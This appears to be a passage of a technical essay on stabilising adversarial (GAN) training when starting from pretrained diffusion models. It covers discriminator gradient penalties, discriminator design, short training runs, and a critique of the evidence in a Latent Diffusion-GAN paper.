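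Starting from a pretrained model does not by itself make adversarial training stable. When Lin and colleagues began adversarial training directly from a video diffusion model, the training collapsed. The model had been trained to remove noise in many small steps, not to generate a video in one. They first had to train it for single-step generation with a squared-error loss, which produced very blurry videos but gave them a usable starting point.

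Even then, training collapsed without a penalty on the discriminator's slope. The discriminator's loss fell to almost zero and the generator produced plain coloured panels, which is much what one would expect from Arjovsky and Bottou's 2017 account. R1, which penalises the squared slope, was impractical because it needs second derivatives that the software for very large models doesn't support. Lin and colleagues instead add a little noise to a real sample and penalise the change in its score. If the slope is 3 and the noise is 0.01, the score changes by about 0.03. Dividing 0.03² by 0.01² gives 9, the same squared slope that R1 would have penalised. Both transformer GANs use this approximation.

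Li and colleagues found that the discriminator's design mattered just as much. Their discriminator reads the features of a frozen vision network. When they put a plain transformer on top, training collapsed, even though the generator had started from SDXL. A version that limits how much each layer can amplify its input trained successfully and reached an FID of 14.54, against 19.02 for a conventional convolutional design. They also had to adapt R1, because their discriminator gives many scores for each picture. The usual shortcut penalises the slope of the average score, so two scores with slopes of 5 and −5 would cancel out and go unpenalised. Their version penalises each score's slope separately.

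A second loss can make training easier too. Autoencoders and speech synthesisers have a correct output to compare with, so the generator still gets a useful gradient when the discriminator's is poor, and it can't drift far from its input. In 2016, pix2pix had the same advantage. But some of the distillation methods work without a second loss once training is under way, and having one doesn't guarantee success. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series, even though the generator also had a reconstruction loss for the missing values.

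The third advantage is that many of these runs are very short. Lin and colleagues kept the image generator from after 350 updates, "before the quality starts to degrade", and trained on video for another 300. BigGAN's developers had also saved a copy from before training went wrong, but after more than a hundred thousand steps. A few hundred updates can be enough for a pretrained model because it has so little left to learn. Long-term stability is therefore less important, but these short runs are not evidence that anyone has achieved it.

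Training can still deteriorate in longer runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the pictures improved quickly, then the FID began to oscillate and slowly got worse. Standard remedies for an overfitting discriminator had little effect. They propose that the discriminator had come to depend on a random mixing of the vision network's features, which earlier designs choose once and keep. Its scores for real and generated pictures differed by about 5 with the original mixing, but by about zero with a new one. Choosing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline in their runs.

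Jun, Ko and Kang (2026), in *Latent Diffusion-GAN*, report a failure on a much longer timescale. They add an adversarial loss to Stable Diffusion and use its autoencoder as the discriminator. The autoencoder decodes a code into a picture and encodes the picture again, and the score is the error between the original code and the new one. The discriminator is trained to make this error small for real codes and large for generated ones. The generator minimises its usual denoising loss plus a hundredth of the score. This training lowered the FID of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 13.79 to 9.42, but multiplying the score's weight by five raised the FID to 10.97.

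For comparison, they trained Diffusion-GAN, an earlier method that combines the two approaches and uses a separate discriminator. It improved at first but began to diverge after about 1.3 million steps, while their own method kept improving until the run ended at two million. This appears to show that an adversarial loss can still destabilise a diffusion model after a long period of apparently normal training.

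But this failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jun and colleagues built the baseline's discriminator themselves, and the failure may be specific to their version of Diffusion-GAN. They describe the test as training from scratch on ImageNet, yet the FIDs they report for it, 9.42 and 13.79, are identical to those from their main experiment on a different dataset. They also argue that their own method converges by treating the generator's loss as a fixed function with a lower bound, but every discriminator update changes that function. The failures in the video and SDXL experiments are more convincing because the researchers restored stability by changing one part of their own system.
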